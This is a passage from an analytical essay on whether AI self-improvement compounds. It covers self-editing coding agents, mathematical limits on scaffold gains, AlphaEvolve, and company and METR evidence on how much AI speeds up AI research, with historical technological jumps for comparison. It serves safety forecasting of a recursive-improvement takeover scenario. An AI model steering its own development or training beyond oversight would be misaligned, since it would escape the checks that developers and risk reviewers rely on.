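| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 16 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 | $8 |

The two score-driven methods gained more than 26 points on the SWE-bench Pro tasks they had practised on and almost nothing on the other two benchmarks, so much of the improvement was probably specific to those tasks. ELITE gained slightly less on SWE-bench Pro but improved by 9 and 5 points on the other two. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the score-driven methods transferred somewhat better, but ELITE still did better on both unfamiliar benchmarks.

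A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost nearly 500 times less than it had in 2025, because the model was cheaper and the system ran fewer tests. Small research groups can now afford to repeat such experiments, so a lack of money shouldn't stop researchers from finding out whether the improvements compound.

ELITE still depends on outside checks. Without the automatic ones, its average score over the three benchmarks fell to 52 per cent, below the starting agent's 63. Reading the code also doesn't reliably find the best change. In one step that Ren and colleagues examined afterwards, the combined agent scored 81.7 per cent, while the best of the seven separate programs scored 83.3 and the worst 3.3.

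That run also has a score for each generation, which is rare. Only five of its ten generations produced an agent that passed the checks. The first successful change raised the number of solved tasks from 36 to 49 out of 60. The next four together raised it only to 52, and the score fell twice along the way.

A slowdown was partly inevitable, because the remaining tasks were fewer and probably harder. But even as a share of the remaining failures, the later generations' gains were smaller. The first change eliminated 13 of 24 failures (54 per cent), while the next four together eliminated 3 of the remaining 11 (27 per cent).

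A second experiment started from an established scaffold, mini-swe-agent, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. The first successful change let the agent solve one more task, the next two added four, and the last three added two. The gains briefly sped up and then slowed, though the numbers are too small to conclude much from. The gains don't appear to have compounded in either experiment.

### When gains must level off

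Perhaps these results were predictable. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) offer a simple mathematical criterion that they call the stationarity dichotomy. If the set of changes an agent can make stays fixed, the gains from repeated revision must shrink towards zero, and they can continue at a steady rate only if that set keeps expanding.

Let V be the quality of the agent's work, V₀ its starting quality, and ηₜ the expected gain in round t. The criterion assumes that every round brings some improvement on average. It then has two parts:

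- If quality can never exceed a ceiling B, all the gains together can't exceed B − V₀, so ηₜ must approach zero.
- If the set of possible changes expands enough to keep every ηₜ above some fixed amount c, where c is greater than zero, quality grows without limit and no fixed ceiling can hold.

Suppose quality starts at 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9. Quality would reach the ceiling after six rounds if it rose by 0.05 each round. If the first gain were 0.15 and each later gain were half the one before, the gains could continue forever, but they would soon be too small to notice.

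A self-editing agent complicates this, because a new tool may let it make changes that were previously out of reach. For example, an agent might write a script that runs each test in isolation, and then use it to check repairs it couldn't check before. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues make two assumptions about such agents:

- Rewriting the scaffold can expand the set of possible changes while the model's weights stay fixed.
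- A given model has an ultimate ceiling, which no scaffold it could build would let it pass.

If both hold, an agent with a frozen model may improve quickly for a while, but its progress must eventually level off. Going further requires changing the weights or the architecture. Ord expects the gains from scaffold loops to run out for much the same reason. For safety, developers should therefore re-examine an agent when its scaffold changes substantially, as well as when the model is retrained.

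The proofs are short and a computer has checked them, but their assumptions are uncertain. The second assumption is doubtful if an agent has access to enough chips, because its scaffold could include a program that trains a new model. The ceiling would then apply only until the agent ran that program.

Meeting the criterion also doesn't show that an explosion will happen. A constant gain in every round satisfies the second part, but progress would then be steady rather than accelerating. Nor do gains need a fixed minimum to add up without limit. The terms of 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … shrink toward zero, yet the sum eventually passes any number. Progress can therefore keep slowing without ever reaching a ceiling.

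No agent can solve more than 100 per cent of a benchmark's tasks, so scores in every experiment described so far would eventually level off even if the agents kept getting better. Testing whether improvement compounds requires a measure with no upper limit, such as how much faster an agent can make a program run.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also looked for levelling off in practice. They had Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku make four successive attempts at 55 software problems. Sonnet's average improvement on its best score so far fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029. They also found that programmers working with AI usually changed less code with each step of a session. But more than 9,000 sessions from before AI tools followed the same pattern, so the slowdown may just reflect how people and machines finish a piece of work. The agents in both studies were revising programs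 rather than themselves.

They propose a better experiment but didn't run it. It would keep the model fixed and give it progressively more powerful scaffolds: first no tools, then the ability to run tests, then to search the code, and finally to write and keep new tools. Researchers would record how many tasks the agent solved at least once in many attempts. If the number rose with each scaffold, the first assumption would look right. If it rose during a run only when the agent could build its own tools, self-editing would be expanding what the agent could do.

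Existing evidence suggests that the success of self-improvement depends heavily on the model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model designed its own improvement process as it went along. This beat human-designed processes with a strong model but did worse than them with a medium one. Together with STOP's failure on GPT-3.5, this result makes it plausible that a better model would gain more from self-editing, so today's levelling off may be a poor guide to how the next generation of models will perform.

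### Systems that change training

A frozen model no longer limits what a system can achieve once the system can improve the model itself. The clearest case is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve made an important calculation in Gemini's own training 23 per cent faster. Because that calculation was a small part of the work, total training time fell by about 1 per cent.

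This is a feedback loop, because Gemini helped to train later Gemini models faster, but the effect was small. A 100-day training run would take 99 days, or about 90 after ten such savings. For the gains to compound, each new Gemini would have to help AlphaEvolve find larger savings than the last one did. Google DeepMind reported only one saving, so we can't tell whether that happened. On this evidence, AlphaEvolve resembles Yudkowsky's optimising compiler, which speeds itself up only once.

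Models can also improve their weights by producing their own training data. Besides STaR and Absolute Zero, Liu and colleagues describe SPIN, in which a model learns by competing against its earlier versions, and R-Zero, in which one model generates problems and another learns to solve them. Each round can start from a better model than the last, so gains could build on one another.

These gains could also fade. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang point to model collapse, in which successive models trained on one another's output lose variety and get worse. Filtering that output helps if a computer can check the answers, as it can for many mathematics and programming problems. It helps much less when the model has to judge its own work, because language models often fail to correct their reasoning without outside feedback.

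Scores can rise from one round of training to the next even if the model hasn't become better at teaching, so higher scores alone don't show whether such methods compound. A direct test would train one fresh copy of the original model on the data generated in round one, and another on the data from round five. If the later data helped more, the system would have become better at teaching. Repeating the comparison over several rounds would show whether the advantage was growing.

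Automated experiment loops change the training code by trial and error. In METR's NanoGPT test, agents soon ran into diminishing returns. The test provides little evidence about whether self-improvement compounds, because the agents never benefited from their own discoveries. They were trying to speed up the training of a network much too small to do research, so the test produced no improved researcher to compare with the original agents.

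Anthropic's test, in which successive Claude models speed up training code, comes closer to the right comparison. Speed isn't capped at 100 per cent, and the newer models did far better than the older ones. But people and a growing supply of chips helped produce each new Claude, so we can't tell from the results how much of the improvement came from the models' own work.

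## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published data on how much their models help with research. Most of it measures activity, such as lines of code, or employees' estimates of how much faster they work. There is less data on how quickly the models improve, but only that data is direct evidence of how fast AI is progressing.

### Code, surveys and research decisions

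In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase in May. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI may write more lines to do the same job. Kwa (2026) points to a METR trial from early 2025 in which developers who could use AI finished changes with roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines. Engineers also use AI to write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The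 fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

Coding is also only part of a researcher's job. Kwa allows for this with a simple formula:

research output = code^½ × other work^½

The exponents are based on the assumption that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If they now produce eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, their output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This figure barely changes if code and other work are somewhat better or worse substitutes for each other. It changes more if AI pads its code. If AI uses 1.8 times as many lines for the same job, useful code has risen only about 4.4-fold and researchers' output about 2.1-fold. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

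Research also needs chips, so to convert this into a speed-up for research as a whole, Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that raises the researchers' uplift to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times as fast, so on these assumptions, writing eight times as much code less than doubles the pace of research. Doubling it would take an uplift of about 3.5.

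The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is the median estimate from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, comparing how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview to what they could produce with no AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as well off if its technical staff had no AI but did all their work, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely, and Anthropic also expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

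In May METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and noted that such questions are hard to answer accurately. In one METR trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Those developers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff, so the same error is unlikely today, but people's impressions of their own speed are unreliable.

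Faster coding would matter less if people still had to make every important decision. Anthropic therefore tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a research problem. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

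Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so these percentages don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Another researcher might have beaten those choices just as often. The improvement between models is more informative, since they faced the same 129 moments. The models probably improved, but each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

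Claude has also run a whole project. Anthropic gave a group of agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-sized models. So the agents were very good at reaching a target someone else had set, which is also the kind of work where code and experiments are easiest to count.

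### METR's study of Anthropic

The most important evidence about the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

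METR measured progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty, because other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the figure from Anthropic's models alone is more reliable.

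The choice of benchmarks could also explain why Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's differ. In May, the AI commentator Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that his best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top end. That might be why Epoch AI's index showed steady growth after 2024. If so, progress has sped up most in the skills that help with AI research, and less on average across all skills.

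METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI's contribution would be about 1.2. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.6, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues inferred. If the pace rose only to 1.4, that factor would be about 1.3.

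Even the lower figure is at the top of the range that some well-informed people expected. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Anthropic's private estimates were higher than its public statements suggested. It said publicly in its August risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is a threshold in its safety policy. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were getting too easy for its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the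 true figure was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low.

The main weakness of METR's study is its redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

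Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

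METR's study is good evidence that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has sped up, because almost every way of analysing the data gives that result. People outside METR and Anthropic have much weaker evidence that AI is the main cause, since they have to trust METR's judgement. That judgement is more credible because METR publicly disagreed with parts of Anthropic's risk report.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

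Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. The day after it came out, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that if overall progress had doubled, AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers far more. The argument has four steps:

1. AI has roughly doubled the overall pace of progress. This accepts METR's central estimate and assumes that AI caused nearly all the acceleration.
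2. Methods are therefore improving two to three times as fast. This assumes that training compute is still growing at its old rate, so that better methods must supply all the extra progress. If methods used to account for half of all progress, they now have to improve three times as fast. If they accounted for two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra extends the range down to two because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.
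3. Finding those methods requires four to nine times as much labour. This assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the extra labour is the square of the extra progress.
4. The uplift today has to be about tenfold. This assumes that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, while Anthropic hires people no faster than before. AI then has to help more and more just to maintain the higher pace.

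A tenfold uplift is as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day. Cotra stresses that this differs from having ten times as many employees, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The arithmetic is sound, but the answer changes a lot with the assumptions in the first three steps. The table shows the uplift needed before the adjustment in the fourth step, if methods used to supply half of all progress:

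| Overall speed-up from AI | Speed-up in methods | Uplift if labour is half of research input | Uplift if labour is a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 14 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 9 | 27 |

The one-third share comes from Ho and Whitfill's estimate of OpenAI's research budget. The lowest figure in the table is close to Kwa's July estimate, and the highest is hard to believe.

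Cotra notes that a tenfold uplift fits informal reports from Anthropic staff, who say the company's internal models give them about a twelvefold uplift. Those reports have the same weakness as the March survey. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life". By Amdahl's law, a tenfold uplift means the work people still do takes at most a tenth of the time the whole job used to take. That is possible if AI also speeds up people's decisions, for instance by preparing the evidence. But deciding what to train and what to trust probably used to take up more than a tenth of the job. An uplift of between three and six times seems to fit the rest of the evidence better.

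Cotra's subtitle goes further and says that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This depends on how quickly the pace itself increases. If progress now runs at twice its old rate, the next twelve months would bring:

| What happens to the pace | Years of progress at the old rate |
|---|---|
| It stays the same | 2.0 |
| It doubles every twelve months | 2.9 |
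| It doubles every six months | 4.3 |
| It doubles every three months | 10.8 |

METR's headline result compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average since, so it shows only one change of pace, which is too little to tell which row is right. If AI's multiplier rose from 1.7 to nearly 10 in a year, as in the earlier example based on Lifland and colleagues' figures, that year would produce roughly four years of progress. Nobody knows how many years of ordinary progress separate today's models from superintelligence. If it is three or four, Cotra's extrapolation could be right, but if it is ten, the pace would have to double about every three months for the extrapolation to hold.

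Cotra's fourth step also makes the extrapolation less certain, because some of each new gain in uplift is needed just to maintain the current pace of progress. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how carefully they have been measured.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

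Google DeepMind reached a very different conclusion about its own work in October, reporting in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It found that AI is automating some parts of the work but people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) adds that the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

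The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) cites a report that AI wrote more than 75 per cent of Google DeepMind's production code. According to the report, the share of code changes in which AI did about three-quarters or more of the work rose from 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September. About 88 per cent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

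The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up progress. Claude wrote a little over 80 per cent of Anthropic's code in May, not much more than the share that AI writes at Google DeepMind. Yet the pace of progress seems to have roughly doubled at Anthropic and hardly changed at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's models may be better at research, or its staff may leave more of the work to them. The two companies also measure progress differently, which may explain some of the gap.

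Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview published on November 29, describing recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He seems to have been using the phrase in its wide sense. If so, his remark is compatible with the October report, because AI can do a lot of useful work without making progress faster than before. Without that work, the laboratory might have slowed down as ideas got harder to find.

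Google also released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks that autumn, but the improvements between them may have been small. Heavy spending could also explain the faster schedule, since Google's parent company was planning to spend about $205 billion on infrastructure during the year. The October measurements are better evidence than an executive's remark, though they could already be out of date.

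OpenAI's account falls between the two. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its staff were writing code faster and running more experiments, but OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

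OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed on November 18 and looked more closely at where the company's agents succeed and fail. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at checking training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. OpenAI concluded that "humans are still central to AI development".

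This unevenness limits how much agents can speed up a whole project. Suppose a project consists of 40 hours of checking training runs and 40 hours of work on difficult inference code. If agents take over 79 per cent of the checking and 25 per cent of the coding, people still have about 38 hours of work, so the project goes only about twice as fast. Even if agents did all the checking, people would still have 30 hours of coding. The real gain could be smaller, since someone has to find and fix the agents' failures.

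Some OpenAI researchers nevertheless use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, which would come to nearly $6 million over 250 working days. OpenAI presumably wouldn't allow this if its managers thought the agents contributed little. The spending suggests that the heaviest users get a lot of help, but they may be a small group whose work is unusually well suited to agents.

### Longer tasks and weaker judgement

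Tests of public models provide a check on the companies' own figures. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 20, 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. On METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reached a horizon of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour for the best models in March 2025.

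Before 2024, time horizons doubled about every seven months, and Anthropic's essay put the more recent doubling time at roughly four months. The change from four months to 3.6 is small, and METR had added new tasks, so it may not mean much. Time horizons have grown faster since 2024, but the recent trend looks closer to a steady exponential than to one whose doubling time keeps shrinking.

Even a steeper curve wouldn't prove that AI was speeding up its own development. Todd explains that many people expect time horizons eventually to grow faster than exponentially anyway, because a model that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks may need little more skill to work for several months. The measured horizon could then rise sharply while the model's underlying abilities improved at a constant rate.

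The horizons are also much longer on METR's tasks than in OpenAI's daily work. An agent that completes 46 per cent of tasks lasting two to four hours has a time horizon of roughly that length, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The comparison is approximate because the models and tasks differ, but it supports Naam's complaint that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities.

METR also tested less tidy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. By contrast, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

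A likely reason for this difference is that reinforcement learning can reward a correct proof immediately, whereas it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Kapoor, who coauthored the work on AI and open-ended research, wasn't surprised by the results and welcomed METR's use of more creative tests.

These failures matter for self-improvement because AI research includes designing evaluations, and a laboratory can't reliably build on a new model if it can't tell whether the model is better. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, as they had on Anthropic's test of research decisions. Weak judgement is an important limit on today's models, but there is little reason to assume it is permanent.

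### What kind of acceleration this is

The clearest candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that it brought more than eight months' worth of progress at the earlier pace in about two months, which put it at least six months ahead of the trend. One possible cause is that Mythos Preview was an unusually large model that used more computing power than the trend would suggest. If so, later models might fall back towards the old pace. Another possible cause is that Anthropic tunes its models more for the benchmarks in its own index.

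Mowshowitz accepts that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in the rate of progress. Anthropic's newer internal models continue the faster rise, which makes that reading much harder to defend. Including them also raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mythos Preview was at most a modest jump within a longer period of faster progress.

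A higher, steady rate of progress fits the public data best, but one year of data is too little to rule out a rate that is still rising. Suppose an index used to rise 15 points a year. It would gain 30 points in the next year if its pace doubled at once and stayed there, or if its pace climbed evenly from one to three times the old value. Halfway through the year, the two paths would be less than four points apart, a gap that would be hard to detect when only a few models come out in that time. By the end of the year, the index would be rising 50% faster on the second path than on the first.

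The case for self-sustaining acceleration is weaker still. Computing power at the leading laboratories was roughly tripling each year. METR found that this growth hadn't sped up, but that doesn't mean progress could continue without more computing power. By Cunningham and colleagues' central estimate, acceleration would sustain itself only if each point on the ECI added about 15 per cent to research effort. If Anthropic's index gained about 29 points in the year and its researchers went from no uplift to Cotra's tenfold, each point would have added only about 8 per cent on average. The true average was probably lower, because AI was already speeding up their work at the start of the year and experiments also need chips. However, the most recent points may have added more than the average, and the threshold would be lower if past algorithmic progress was faster than estimated. On present evidence,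 AI has probably moved Anthropic to a faster rate of progress that still depends on a growing supply of chips, while Google DeepMind's October figures show no comparable change.

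## How often technologies jump and whether a jump in AI would be visible

The measurements from Anthropic cover little more than a year at one company, so they are a poor guide to how likely a jump is. Other technologies have much longer histories. We should expect a large jump in AI without any special argument if such jumps were common in those technologies, but we would need a strong argument if they were very rare.

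### Searching history for jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The researchers collected suggestions of sudden advances and chose a measure for each, such as how much cotton one person could gin in a day. They then fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to the earlier data and calculated how many years early each new record came.

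AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of which were "large", meaning at least a hundred years. Many of these could be accidents of patchy data. Only ten events produced a large jump from a trend clear enough to make the break obvious. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes all ten and suggests reasons for most of them:

| Event | What jumped | Possible reason |
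|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | It began a century of rapid pyramid building |
| The steamship Great Eastern | Size of ships | One engineer's ambition |
| Atlantic telegraph cables, 1858 and 1866 | Speed of short messages | Electric signals replaced ships |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | Planes could finally fly far enough |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | A new theory of bridge design and a very busy crossing |
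| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | A new source of energy |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude | Its makers gave up accuracy and payload for range |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering weapons | A missile has to fly very fast to get that far |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | A new class of materials |

Nuclear weapons are the most famous case. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Explosive power had doubled twice in a thousand years, then doubled about eleven more times in one step. At the old pace, that step would have taken about 5,600 years, though AI Impacts estimates about 7,000.

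Grace lists several possible causes. Physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, and by the time governments understood its potential, it was already worth a huge effort. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A chain reaction also needs a minimum mass of material. Under the LessWrong post *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one commenter argued that physics alone doesn't explain the suddenness, because producing enough uranium and plutonium was a large part of the work, but another disagreed.

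The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic shows how steady progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed ocean liners reached only around 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been six years ahead of the ships. Planes kept getting faster, but they couldn't break the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, roughly 350 years ahead of the trend in crossing speeds.

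Anyone who had plotted the speed and range of planes could have predicted this. AI research might jump in a similar way if agents keep getting faster but laboratories can't leave them unsupervised until they are reliable enough. Plotting the agents' speed and reliability separately would then give some warning.

### What the record implies for AI

Of the trends AI Impacts studied, 32 per cent had at least one large, clear jump. Grace treats this as an upper bound, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain one. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count on LessWrong, judged that 12 of 50 technologies involved a big discontinuity. Its author supposes that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would make the share 8 per cent.

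These figures are hard to turn into a forecast. Each trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance per year of a large, clear jump, which gives a 1 per cent chance over ten years. But such jumps also made up 1.4 per cent of new records. If AI sets five new records a year, that rate gives a 51 per cent chance over ten years. The yearly rate is probably too low for AI, because it includes long periods when technology hardly changed. The rate per record is almost certainly too high, because it gives a model released two months after the previous record the same chance of a jump as a bridge built twenty years after the previous record.

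The study also leaves out jumps that would matter a great deal in AI. AI Impacts counted only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has been rising about 15 points a year, so a jump would have to be at least 150 points to count. GPT-5 scores only 20 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model two years ahead of the trend, or about 30 points, could be dangerous but would not have been counted.

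None of the 38 trends involved a technology that did its own research. Since self-improvement would mainly change the speed of progress, the closest precedents may be sharp changes in a trend's growth rate. Grace found such changes in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for instance, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, we should expect faster progress after a jump in AI, even if the jump had an ordinary cause.

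Earlier progress in AI was fairly smooth. AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress in computer chess between 1984 and 2018, and the largest was about five years. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in labelling images, though there was only a very short trend to compare it with.

Reasoning models are a better candidate for a jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures of AI progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others, the same combination Grace found in older technologies.

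### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Around 2022 many researchers thought that language models gained some abilities abruptly as they grew. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lacked it, large ones had it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, but a version with 13 billion parameters did much better.

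Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of this came from the scoring. An exact-match test gives a model no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the scores of GPT-3 models rose smoothly with size. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities they examined in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both of them all-or-nothing or close to it. They also made abilities seem to emerge suddenly in ordinary image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains.

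The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps in a row, and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes 0.9^20 of its attempts, or 12 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, it finishes 82 per cent. The table shows a model whose error rate halves with each generation:

| Errors per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps |
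|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 60% | 8% |
| 1.25% | 78% | 28% |
| 0.6% | 88% | 53% |

The model improves at the same rate throughout, but on the longer task it looks useless for three generations and then gets good quickly.

Later work supported parts of both positions. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of different sizes and found that performance on some tests stayed at chance until the model's error at predicting text fell below a certain value. This happened even with smoother scoring rules, so the choice of scoring rule does not explain every threshold. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning smaller models on a task often let them predict when larger models would acquire the ability, but only for models trained with up to about four times as much computing power. Schaeffer and others found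 that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probability a model gives to each wrong answer as well as the right one.

Many apparent jumps were therefore smooth improvements measured on an unhelpful scale, but people often worked out the helpful scale only afterwards. A smooth trend is reassuring only if someone was tracking it beforehand. The unhelpful scale can also still measure what matters in practice. A hacker who needs 100 correct steps to break into a network cares about the right-hand column of the table, and so does the network's owner.

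This dispute was also about how abilities change with model size, not over time. If an ability appears over a tenfold range of effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the change takes about a year. A laboratory that releases a model every two months would spread the change over six releases, while one that releases a model once a year could see its models go from failure to success in a single release.

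### The shape of the curve depends on the measure

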